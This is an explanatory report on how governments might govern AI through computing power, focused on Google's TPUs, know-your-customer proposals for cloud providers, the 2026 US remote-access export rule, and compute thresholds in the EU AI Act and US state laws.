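# Google TPUs and the Governance of AI Computing Power

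## What is a TPU, and why regulate chips at all?

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for artificial intelligence. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, and uses them in Search, Photos and Maps. For years, outside customers could only rent TPUs through Google Cloud. In the second quarter of 2026, Google began delivering TPUs to customers' own data centers.

The change bears on the idea in AI policy that governments can govern AI by governing the computing power, or "compute", that it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued for this idea at length. At the time, Nvidia dominated the market for AI chips with its graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google kept its own chips in its own buildings. Google now sells its chips as well. Which parts of the argument hold for a TPU depends a good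 deal on whether Google is using the chip, renting it out or selling it.

### What the chip does

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), and a TPU is a chip built to do this quickly. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, its central circuit reads data from memory once and passes it through thousands of small arithmetic units, which accumulate the results as the data moves through. A more general processor repeatedly accesses memory for intermediate results, which takes time and energy.

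Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, while chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Specification sheets list a chip's peak speed, which it reaches only if its arithmetic units are always busy. A real training run achieves only a fraction of that peak because it loses time to interruptions, which Google Cloud says include data transfer delays, hardware resets and saving backups.

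Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, performs 4,614 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, according to Google Cloud's technical documentation, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. A speed quoted without a bit length is therefore hard to interpret. When Google unveiled Ironwood in 2025, it claimed more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the most powerful supercomputer. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted that Google had counted 8-bit operations for its own machine and 64-bit operations for El Capitan.

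Training a large model takes many chips working together. Google wires Ironwood chips into cubes of 64, four along each edge, with direct links from each chip to its nearest neighbors in three dimensions. A full pod has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips. The links inside a pod carry dozens of times more data per second than each chip's connection to the data center network, which lets thousands of chips work on one job as if they were a single computer. Customers can rent a whole pod or a "slice" of one, starting at four chips.

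A pod of 9,216 chips, each with a peak speed of 4,614 trillion FLOP per second, has a peak speed of about 4.25 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 42.5 exaFLOP per second. If a pod could sustain that peak for a whole day, it would perform about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

In April 2026 Google announced an eighth generation of TPUs, with one chip for training (TPU 8t) and another mainly for running finished models (TPU 8i). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists a peak of 12,600 trillion FLOP per second for the 8t and 9,600 chips per pod. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* puts the pod at 121 exaFLOP per second, nearly three times the figure for its predecessor, but the new figure is for 4-bit numbers and the old one is for 8-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the matrix circuit. If so, the 8t performs about 6,300 trillion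 8-bit operations per second, and an 8t pod is closer to 1.4 times as fast as its predecessor at the same precision.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 |
| Peak per chip, 16-bit (trillion FLOP per second) | 2,307 | |
| Peak per chip, 8-bit (trillion FLOP per second) | 4,614 | about 6,300 (inferred) |
| Peak per chip, 4-bit (trillion FLOP per second) | | 12,600 |
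| Peak per pod | 42.5 exaFLOP per second (8-bit) | 121 exaFLOP per second (4-bit) |

Ironwood is the safer chip to base calculations on, because Google publishes the chip's speed at the two bit lengths that matter most for training. Any cloud customer can also rent Ironwood, but Google Cloud still listed the 8t as "coming soon" in November 2026.

### Using, renting and selling

Google has more AI compute than anyone else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns AI chips, estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, roughly a quarter of the world total. That share may be slightly too high, because the world total leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPUs, though Google also owns Nvidia chips.

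The largest single user of Google's computing power is probably Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. An analyst at Epoch AI guesses that it uses slightly under half, which fits the company's stated priorities. When asked in July 2026 how Google allocates scarce TPUs, chief executive Sundar Pichai put frontier model development first, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Google's consumer and business products also use TPUs.

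Google also rents TPUs to other companies through Google Cloud. By October 2026 it had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers, Google Cloud's chief executive Thomas Kurian told investors (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The trading firm Citadel Securities uses Ironwood for quantitative research, Nuro trains self-driving software on TPUs, and Lightricks trains video-generation models on them.

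Selling is the new part, and so far the smallest. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported in July that Google still kept the bulk of its TPUs, either for itself or to rent out. Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent Alphabet, said the same week that only a small part of the revenue from existing sales agreements would arrive in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. The growth may be steep. A Morgan Stanley analyst, whose forecast appears in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts' worth of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts' worth in 2027. (The industry measures large orders by the electricity they draw.)

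Ashkenazi did not name the first buyers, but some names have come out since. Meta, the owner of Facebook, now runs AI models for its users on TPUs in its own data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Kurian has described direct sales as one of three TPU businesses, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is among the buyers. It also has a deal for TPU capacity with Google and Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google design TPUs, as Constellation Research notes.

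Some arrangements fall between a rental and a sale, because the TPUs go to another company but the final user still rents them. Google has a cloud computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, and Kurian counts this venture as his third TPU business. Google also has agreements with the cloud company Oracle and the infrastructure provider Crux AI to offer TPU systems to customers.

### The case for regulating compute

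A government might care where these chips are because AI depends on computing power, or compute. Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, list compute as one of the ingredients of an AI system, along with data, algorithms and skilled people. Adding more compute has reliably produced more capable models, so developers have bought a lot of it. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

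Compute is a good target for regulation because it is physical as well as important. Algorithms are important too, but anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and nobody can recall it. While one person is using a chip, another cannot. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" derives four useful properties from compute's physical nature: it is detectable, excludable (someone can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. The paper rates compute high on all four, and data, algorithms and talent high on none.

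They argue that these properties would strengthen three capacities of government. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through cloud companies' reports of very large computing jobs. Allocation means influencing who gets to build what, as the United States and Britain already do by funding computing centers for researchers who could not otherwise afford the hardware. Enforcement means responding when someone breaks a rule, by withholding compute or, more speculatively, through limits built into the hardware.

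Governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its ingredients, which is an argument against regulating chips. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI as well, but doubt that these would be enough for the worst risks. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one system, while running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Once someone has leaked or stolen the model, copies can run in places no regulator will find. Sastry and colleagues would therefore focus on training, when work on a dangerous model is still large-scale and conspicuous.

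This argument is persuasive for big training runs but much weaker for anything smaller, and the authors are fairly open about that. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and a specialized model, in biology for example, might be dangerous without having needed much compute. The authors also warn that compute controls could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. The 19 authors disagree about which policies would be desirable.

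### Do the four properties hold for TPUs?

A data center full of TPUs is about as easy to detect as one full of GPUs. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a TPU cluster drawing similar power would be no easier to hide. But satellite images do not show whether the racks inside a building hold TPUs, GPUs or ordinary servers, or whether the machines are training a model or answering search queries. To learn that, a regulator needs the operator's records, and Google operates most TPUs. Selling TPUs leaves a trace in Alphabet's accounts that internal use did not, but it also spreads the chips among operators who each keep their own records.

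A second difficulty is that one training run can be spread across distant sites. The paper acknowledged in a footnote that detection would get harder if developers learned to do this. Google now offers it as a product. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that the company's Virgo network lets customers join a million AI chips in several data centers into one supercomputer. Each site would still be big enough to notice, but an observer can no longer use the size of one building to infer the size of the largest job it could be part of.

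The computing power of TPUs is fairly easy to quantify. Google publishes the specifications, so anyone who knows the number of chips can work out their peak speed, as long as they account for the bit length of the operations. Renting allows a tighter estimate, because the provider also knows how many chips each customer had and for how long. A customer who rents 2,048 Ironwood chips for 30 days, for example, could perform no more than about 2.4 × 10^25 8-bit operations, even at peak speed the whole time. Legal thresholds for AI models use totals of this kind, and Google can calculate this limit without looking at the customer's data or code. After a sale, the same calculation gives only what the chips could do if they ran continuously for years, and the buyer holds the records that would narrow the estimate.

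Of the reasons to regulate chips, supply chain concentration applies least well to TPUs. Sastry and colleagues give Nvidia more than 90% of the market for data center GPU design, but that figure leaves out TPUs, which are not GPUs and which Google was not selling in 2024. Nvidia's orders therefore cover less of the world's AI compute than the figure suggests. The paper mentions Google as one of three dominant cloud providers and as a company large enough to own its compute, but does not treat it as a rival chip supplier. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, and a policy that relied on Nvidia as the gatekeeper would have missed much of it.

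Further up the supply chain, production is still concentrated. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, also makes the eighth-generation TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Design is slightly less concentrated, since MediaTek has joined Broadcom as a partner, ending the exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015. Manufacturing is therefore still a chokepoint for both TPUs and GPUs. A government that acts there can limit how many chips exist, but not what people do with them afterwards.

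The four properties don't really capture another kind of concentration. Google designs TPUs, owns most of them, rents them to others and trains its own frontier models on them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, including Google, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator has few companies to deal with. This is convenient when those companies are reporting on their customers, but less so when the customer is another division of the same company.

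### Who can switch it off

Excludability is the property that a sale changes most. Sastry and colleagues tie it to physical possession. Running a computation requires either possessing chips or renting time on chips that someone else possesses, and whoever possesses the chips can keep others from using them. Instructions reach a chip over a network, which the possessor configures and can, as a last resort, physically disconnect.

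Suppose Google learns, three weeks into the month, that the customer renting 2,048 chips is breaking a safety law. Google can stop the job and close the account that afternoon without moving the chips, and somebody else can use them the next day. Google keeps this power to refuse service for as long as the contract runs. The paper describes something like this when it suggests that regulators could work with cloud providers to shut down an offending system immediately.

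A seller can refuse a buyer only before delivering the hardware. After that, the buyer runs the network and decides who uses it. A government can still order the buyer to stop, and the order would very likely work on a company like Meta, whose offices and staff are within reach of American courts. But it depends on the buyer obeying, and a buyer who is abroad or has quietly passed the hardware on may not.

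Google keeps some leverage over customers who buy its TPUs. Kurian told investors that a TPU system includes system software, compilers and optical networking along with the chips. A customer who wants updates and spare parts therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Google. But this leverage is limited because JAX and TorchTPU, two of the main software packages for programming TPUs, are open source, so a buyer who fell out with Google could probably keep working for a good while. Controls built into the chip might give a seller more leverage, if anyone can make them reliable.

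Rental is still not safe by default. A foreign customer can use a rented chip without the chip crossing a border, so export controls that apply only to shipments don't cover the rental, and governments have turned to customer checks and rules on remote access to fill the gap. The power to exclude users also belongs to Google, and a government can use it only through law or Google's cooperation. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, there is no third party that could deny it access, so a government would have to order Google itself to stop. Orders to TSMC or Broadcom would delay future chips but would not affect those already running.

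With Oracle, Crux AI and the Blackstone venture, a company other than the user may still be able to cut off the user's access, but that company need not be Google. Each such deal can add another company whose records a regulator would need and whose staff would have to act on an order. Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom raises the same issue less obviously. A deal for "capacity" sounds like rental, but if the machines are in a building that Anthropic runs, Anthropic is the one that can disconnect them.

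## Do know-your-customer rules reach TPU users?

Google can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but this does little for a regulator unless Google knows who the customer is and roughly what the customer is doing. Banks have long been subject to "know-your-customer" (KYC) rules, which require them to verify their clients' identities, keep records and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government impose the same kind of rules on companies that rent out computing power.

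### A banking rule for chips

The scheme would apply only to very large customers. Egan and Heim suggest initially setting the threshold at the total number of operations used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. A provider can estimate a customer's total from its billing records. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms achieved the same capability with less compute, or raise it if society got better at coping with powerful models.

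The provider would know in advance about most customers above the threshold, since an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team. Where the total is uncertain, the provider would keep a running count of operations, with warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4, and a customer rents 2,048 Ironwood chips. If Google counts every chip at its 8-bit peak, the customer reaches the first warning after about 12 days, the second after about 20, and the threshold on day 25. Real runs fall short of peak speed, so Google would tend to check too early. A customer who crossed the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

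The checks resemble those for opening a corporate bank account. The provider collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the names of the "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It then checks this information against government registries. The customer describes in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who else will be renting it. After that, the provider watches for unexpected usage, such as activity that looks like training from a customer who planned to run a finished model. It also keeps a record of the customers it served or turned away.

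Providers would report to the government only those customers who match a "high-risk" profile, which the government would write. Egan and Heim suggest possible criteria, including being on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations under export restrictions), having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, and requesting far more compute than the best current models need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end a reported customer's service.

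Banking is a mixed precedent. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Some customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to try something similar. Compliance with financial crime rules cost American institutions about $40 billion in 2022. A compute scheme should be far cheaper because it would involve a few large providers and a small number of their customers.

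### What Google can tell from a bill

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further by giving compute providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores high-level information about who used how much compute. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of their claims about their work, and as an enforcer, it restricts access for customers who break the rules. Airlines already do much of this for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

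The verifier's job is the hardest, because a cloud provider normally cannot look at its customers' code or data. It does have billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much compute a job used and to classify the job, for instance as training a large model or running one for many users. The provider cannot tell from this information what data a model trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Customers might one day be able to prove this without revealing their secrets, but that needs more research.

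Google is well placed to make the estimates that Heim and colleagues have in mind, because it knows how the chips in a customer's slice are linked as well as how many there are and how long they are rented. A customer who takes 2,048 directly linked chips for a month is more likely to be training a model than one who takes 500 separate four-chip slices and uses them mostly during office hours. The customer's choice between the TPU 8t, which is designed for training, and the 8i may also help Google tell whether they are training a model.

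These are still educated guesses. Large models can need many linked chips to run as well as to train, and Egan and Heim concede that it isn't always clear which a customer is doing. A customer's total compute also doesn't equal the training compute of any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that repeated attempts in developing a model can bring the total to between two and four times the compute of the training run itself.

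### From cloud accounts to export controls

The United States has come close to adopting part of this scheme. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify and record the identities of their foreign customers. His concern was hacking, so the order covered small accounts as well as large ones. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for providers to also report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models.

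In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry this out, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. The 2021 order could still support identity checks, but the duty to report AI training lost its main legal basis. Neither duty would have applied to American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers working on frontier AI, arguing that an American company could also build a dangerous model.

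Export controls have since become the main way to impose KYC rules. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for certain chip exports to China, including that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The recipient has to run these checks because the chip's seller cannot run them on remote users itself.

Cloud rental was a much larger gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

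### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap in November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or later moves them between or within foreign countries. They need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will consider applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

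The headquarters test depends on where the ultimate parent company is based, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. In practice this is a know-your-customer duty, though its purpose is to identify one group of customers, not everyone doing frontier AI work.

A volume of compute is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Ironwood's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 4,614, so its TPP is 4,614 × 8 = 36,912. Its TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, which it processes half as fast. It takes 326 Ironwood chips,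 about 3.5% of a pod, to exceed 12,000,000 TPP. The newer TPU 8t has a TPP of 12,600 × 4 = 50,400, so 239 chips would exceed the threshold.

This threshold is much lower than the one Egan and Heim had in mind. They count the total operations a customer has run, while the bureau counts the capacity a data center makes available. Even running constantly at peak speed, 326 Ironwood chips would need about five months to perform 2 × 10^25 operations. The bureau's threshold is also easier to apply to a new customer, because the provider knows the number of chips on the first day.

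Several provisions matter for a company with many sites, or one that buys its chips from someone else:

- **Linked data centers.** Capacity counts together across facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Google's Virgo network links sites for a single job, so Google can hardly count each building separately when a customer uses it.
- **Later changes of use.** A data center that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips may need a license then, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.
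- **Existing services.** Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to obtain a license, which gives them until February 17, 2027. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions".

The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues, and suggests operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also says the bureau's legal claims are "contestable" where they concern data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule existed.

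Another complaint is about who wrote the rule. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

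Egan and Heim raised the more basic objection in 2023, before the rule existed, when they argued against a blanket ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. They warned that a ban would give up the control that a provider keeps over rented chips, and might push Chinese customers toward hardware that Americans can neither see nor control. The bureau has stopped short of a ban, since small rentals need no license and large ones can get one. Whether Egan and Heim's worry comes true will depend mostly on how many licenses the bureau grants.

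### TPUs at home and abroad

The rule almost certainly covers TPUs, although the title of Morrison Foerster's summary mentions only GPUs. It applies to export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, among others, and these depend on a chip's performance rather than its maker or name. Since 2023, 3A090 has included data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and Ironwood's TPP is nearly eight times that.

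The rule is less clear about chips that Google runs inside the United States. On the most likely reading, Google needs no license under this rule to rent TPUs in Iowa to a Chinese company, though it would need one to equip a data center in Finland for the same customer. The license requirement applies to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which in export law means a change of user or use within a foreign country. A TPU that Google installs in Iowa and leaves there goes through none of these. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas" data centers, and the press release to "third countries". However, the bureau also writes of data centers "wherever located", which sounds worldwide.

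This makes some sense, since American courts can easily reach chips in Iowa. But a regulator would still have to know that the Chinese customer was using them. The customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have addressed this problem, which makes its absence more important.

The rule also favors Google's own use over sales in some places. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for American companies are exempt from this requirement as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Google can therefore equip its own data center in Singapore with some extra paperwork, while a Singaporean company that wants the same TPUs has to wait for a license.

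Google's sales to Chinese subsidiaries were already a sensitive issue before the rule. Combs (2026), in *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*, covered a July report that Google and OpenAI were selling technology to "blacklisted" companies. OpenAI sells access to models, not chips, so the sales were presumably of AI models and services rather than TPUs. A KYC scheme for compute would mostly not cover such sales. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, because the customer doesn't control the hardware. The new rule might cover some of these sales, since it includes "indirect" access to computing power, but nobody has tested how broadly that word applies.

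### When there is no customer, or the customer is a rival

All of these proposals assume that the provider and the customer are separate. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, it is both. Verifying Google DeepMind's identity would be pointless, and the remote access rule is irrelevant because Google is headquartered in California.

The KYC proposals discuss this problem. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might also monitor and record their internal use, though they expect this would need a new executive order. Heim and colleagues say more firmly that a company should not be able to avoid the guidelines by calling its usage "internal" or by failing to name itself as a customer.

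That would fix the definition, and Google could produce the records, since it has to divide scarce TPUs among its own teams. But Google would be reporting on its own most important project, so it would have more reason to hide something than a cloud provider reporting on an outside customer. A regulator would need another way to check, such as audits or the whistleblower rewards that Egan and Heim propose for the cloud industry generally.

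When Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, Google can independently observe their use, but it is also a competitor that sells Gemini against Claude. Google could learn a good deal about the size and timing of the next Claude model from how many chips Anthropic uses and when. It already has much of this information because it bills Anthropic. A KYC law would require Google to study it, and perhaps to ask what the compute is for. If Google also had to enforce the law, it might have to decide whether to shut down a rival's training run.

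Heim and colleagues answer the general worry about confidentiality by limiting the information involved. Providers would rely on high-level data that they mostly hold already, and would often release it only after a violation or a legal demand. Heim and colleagues also point out that the customers would be large corporations, while the strictest privacy laws protect individuals. They say less about competition, where they expect a limited effect because few companies are involved, and they leave a full antitrust analysis to others.

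The small numbers are part of the problem for Anthropic and Google. It would probably be safer to send the records to a regulator or to a compliance team walled off from Google DeepMind, and to let Google cut off a competitor only on a government order. A regulator would have to combine records from several companies anyway, because Anthropic also uses Amazon's cloud and neither provider sees its total use. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both lists. They would first want the government to clarify that antitrust law allows such exchanges.

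When Google transfers TPUs to another company, the KYC duty passes to that company. If Oracle owns TPU systems and rents them out, Oracle is the compute provider and holds the usage records. This may work well enough with Oracle, one of the large cloud companies that Egan and Heim expected to have the resources for KYC. It would work less well with smaller resellers, or where a contract leaves it unclear whether Google or its partner operates the machines. Egan and Heim would have providers look into anyone who sublets their compute, but this would not cover a company that has sold its chips outright, because it no longer provides the compute that runs on them.

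Meta is a harder case because it runs TPUs in its own data centers for its own products. Heim and colleagues count Meta as a compute provider, though one that mainly provides compute to itself. That makes Meta its own customer, as Google is with Gemini, and Google no longer has usage records that anyone could use to check what Meta reports.

Export controls cover more of what happens after a chip is sold than the KYC proposals do. Before shipping TPUs abroad, Google has to consider who the buyer's customers will be, because it needs a license if it knows the buyer will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. If the buyer takes on such customers later, the buyer needs the license. But the rule doesn't address dangerous work by anyone else. A French or American developer could train any model on the same chips, and the rule would give nobody a reason to investigate.

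## How do compute thresholds apply to models trained on TPUs?

Unlike customer checks and export controls, which depend on who is using a chip, compute thresholds depend on how much computing is involved. They can therefore also cover an American company that trains a model on its own chips. They come in two kinds. A training threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model. A cluster threshold applies to the number of operations per second that a group of connected chips could perform, regardless of what the chips are used for.

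### Biden's two thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used both kinds. According to the Federal Register (2023), the training threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A company that was developing such a model, or had shown that it intended to, had to tell the government about its training plans, its security measures and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

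The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, for machines in a single data center connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This threshold is fairly consistent with the threshold of 10^26 operations, since a cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak speed would perform that many in about 29 days.

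For TPUs, the two duties could fall on different companies. Google would have reported the large clusters it possessed, whether it used them itself or rented them out, and a company that bought TPUs would have reported its own. Whoever was developing a model had to report it. These figures were provisional, pending definitions from the Commerce Department, and both duties ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

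Cluster thresholds still appear in proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, two of which would prohibit clusters above a speed limit, set at 10^19 operations per second in Miotti's proposal and 10^20 in Aguirre's. One Ironwood pod has a peak of 4.25 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second, more than four times the lower limit. Miotti's proposal would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^17 operations per second, which 22 Ironwood chips would reach.

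### The laws now in force

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it covers a model that Google trains in Iowa and offers in the EU.

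According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if the model appears equally capable or influential. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models.

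Companies can notify the European Commission about a model before training starts. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), reproduced by PPC Land (2025), note that companies allocate chips to a large run well in advance. They should therefore estimate the run's total training compute before it begins and notify the Commission if the estimate meets the threshold. A promise of good safeguards is not a valid reason for an exemption.

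Three American states have kept Biden's figure of 10^26. California's governor signed its law in September 2025 and New York's in December, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, and was the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The Illinois law and New York's amended law take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties in Illinois apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Google.

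### How long a pod takes

The Commission's guidelines allow two ways of estimating training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve. The guidelines mention "GPUs or other hardware units", so the formula works for TPUs too.

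One Ironwood pod running 8-bit operations at an assumed 40% utilization performs 9,216 × 4.614 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.7 × 10^19, operations per second. At that rate, it reaches 10^25 operations in about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. With 16-bit operations, the peak speed is half as high, so it takes twice as long.

| Training threshold | One pod, 8-bit | One pod, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (Biden's order, biological models) | 1.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
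| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 6.8 days | 13.6 days |
| 10^26 (Biden's order and three state laws) | 68 days | 136 days |

Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers is one operation, and so is multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Precision still matters here because it affects how fast the chip works. A developer who switches a given training run from 16-bit to 8-bit finishes sooner, with the same total number of operations.

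The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit peak speeds makes it hard to estimate the total from outside. Suppose a regulator knows only that a company used one pod for ten days at 40% utilization. The company performed about 1.5 × 10^25 operations if it used 8-bit arithmetic and 7.3 × 10^24 if it used 16-bit, so the regulator cannot tell whether the model is above the European threshold. Many training runs mix precisions, which would put the total somewhere in between. The guidelines accept estimates within about 30% of the true figure, but an estimate based on the wrong peak speed would be off by a factor of two.

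Cluster thresholds depend on precision more directly, because they measure speed. At 8-bit precision, three Ironwood pods exceed the 10^20 operations per second in Biden's order, but at 16-bit it takes five. A single pod of the newer TPU 8t would exceed it at the 4-bit speed Google advertises, though not at 8-bit. The order covered capacity "for training AI", so a company could have disputed whether 4-bit speed counted. The US export-control measure, total processing performance, mostly avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length.

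The guidelines' second method does not depend on the hardware. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, discusses both methods and warns that compute is harder to estimate for complex architectures.

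A model's compute total depends on which activities count as training, as well as on the arithmetic. The Commission includes fine-tuning, which is further training on more specific material, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments, and the compute used to train a large "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A company could therefore train one model far above the threshold and distill it into a capable model that stays below it.

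### Gemini and the single data center

Google has trained Gemini models in more than one data center at a time. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, on TPUs at several sites. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar arrangement with several pods of an earlier TPU. Both reports name the type of chip, but neither gives the total number of operations used in training.

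Outsiders have to estimate how much compute Google used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the European threshold and half the American one. An Ironwood pod would need 34 days to do that much computation at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization. Later flagship models have probably used more, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular one has passed 10^26 FLOP without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run. Google must report training compute to the European Commission to two significant digits for any model above the European threshold, but only the model's name has to appear on the public list.

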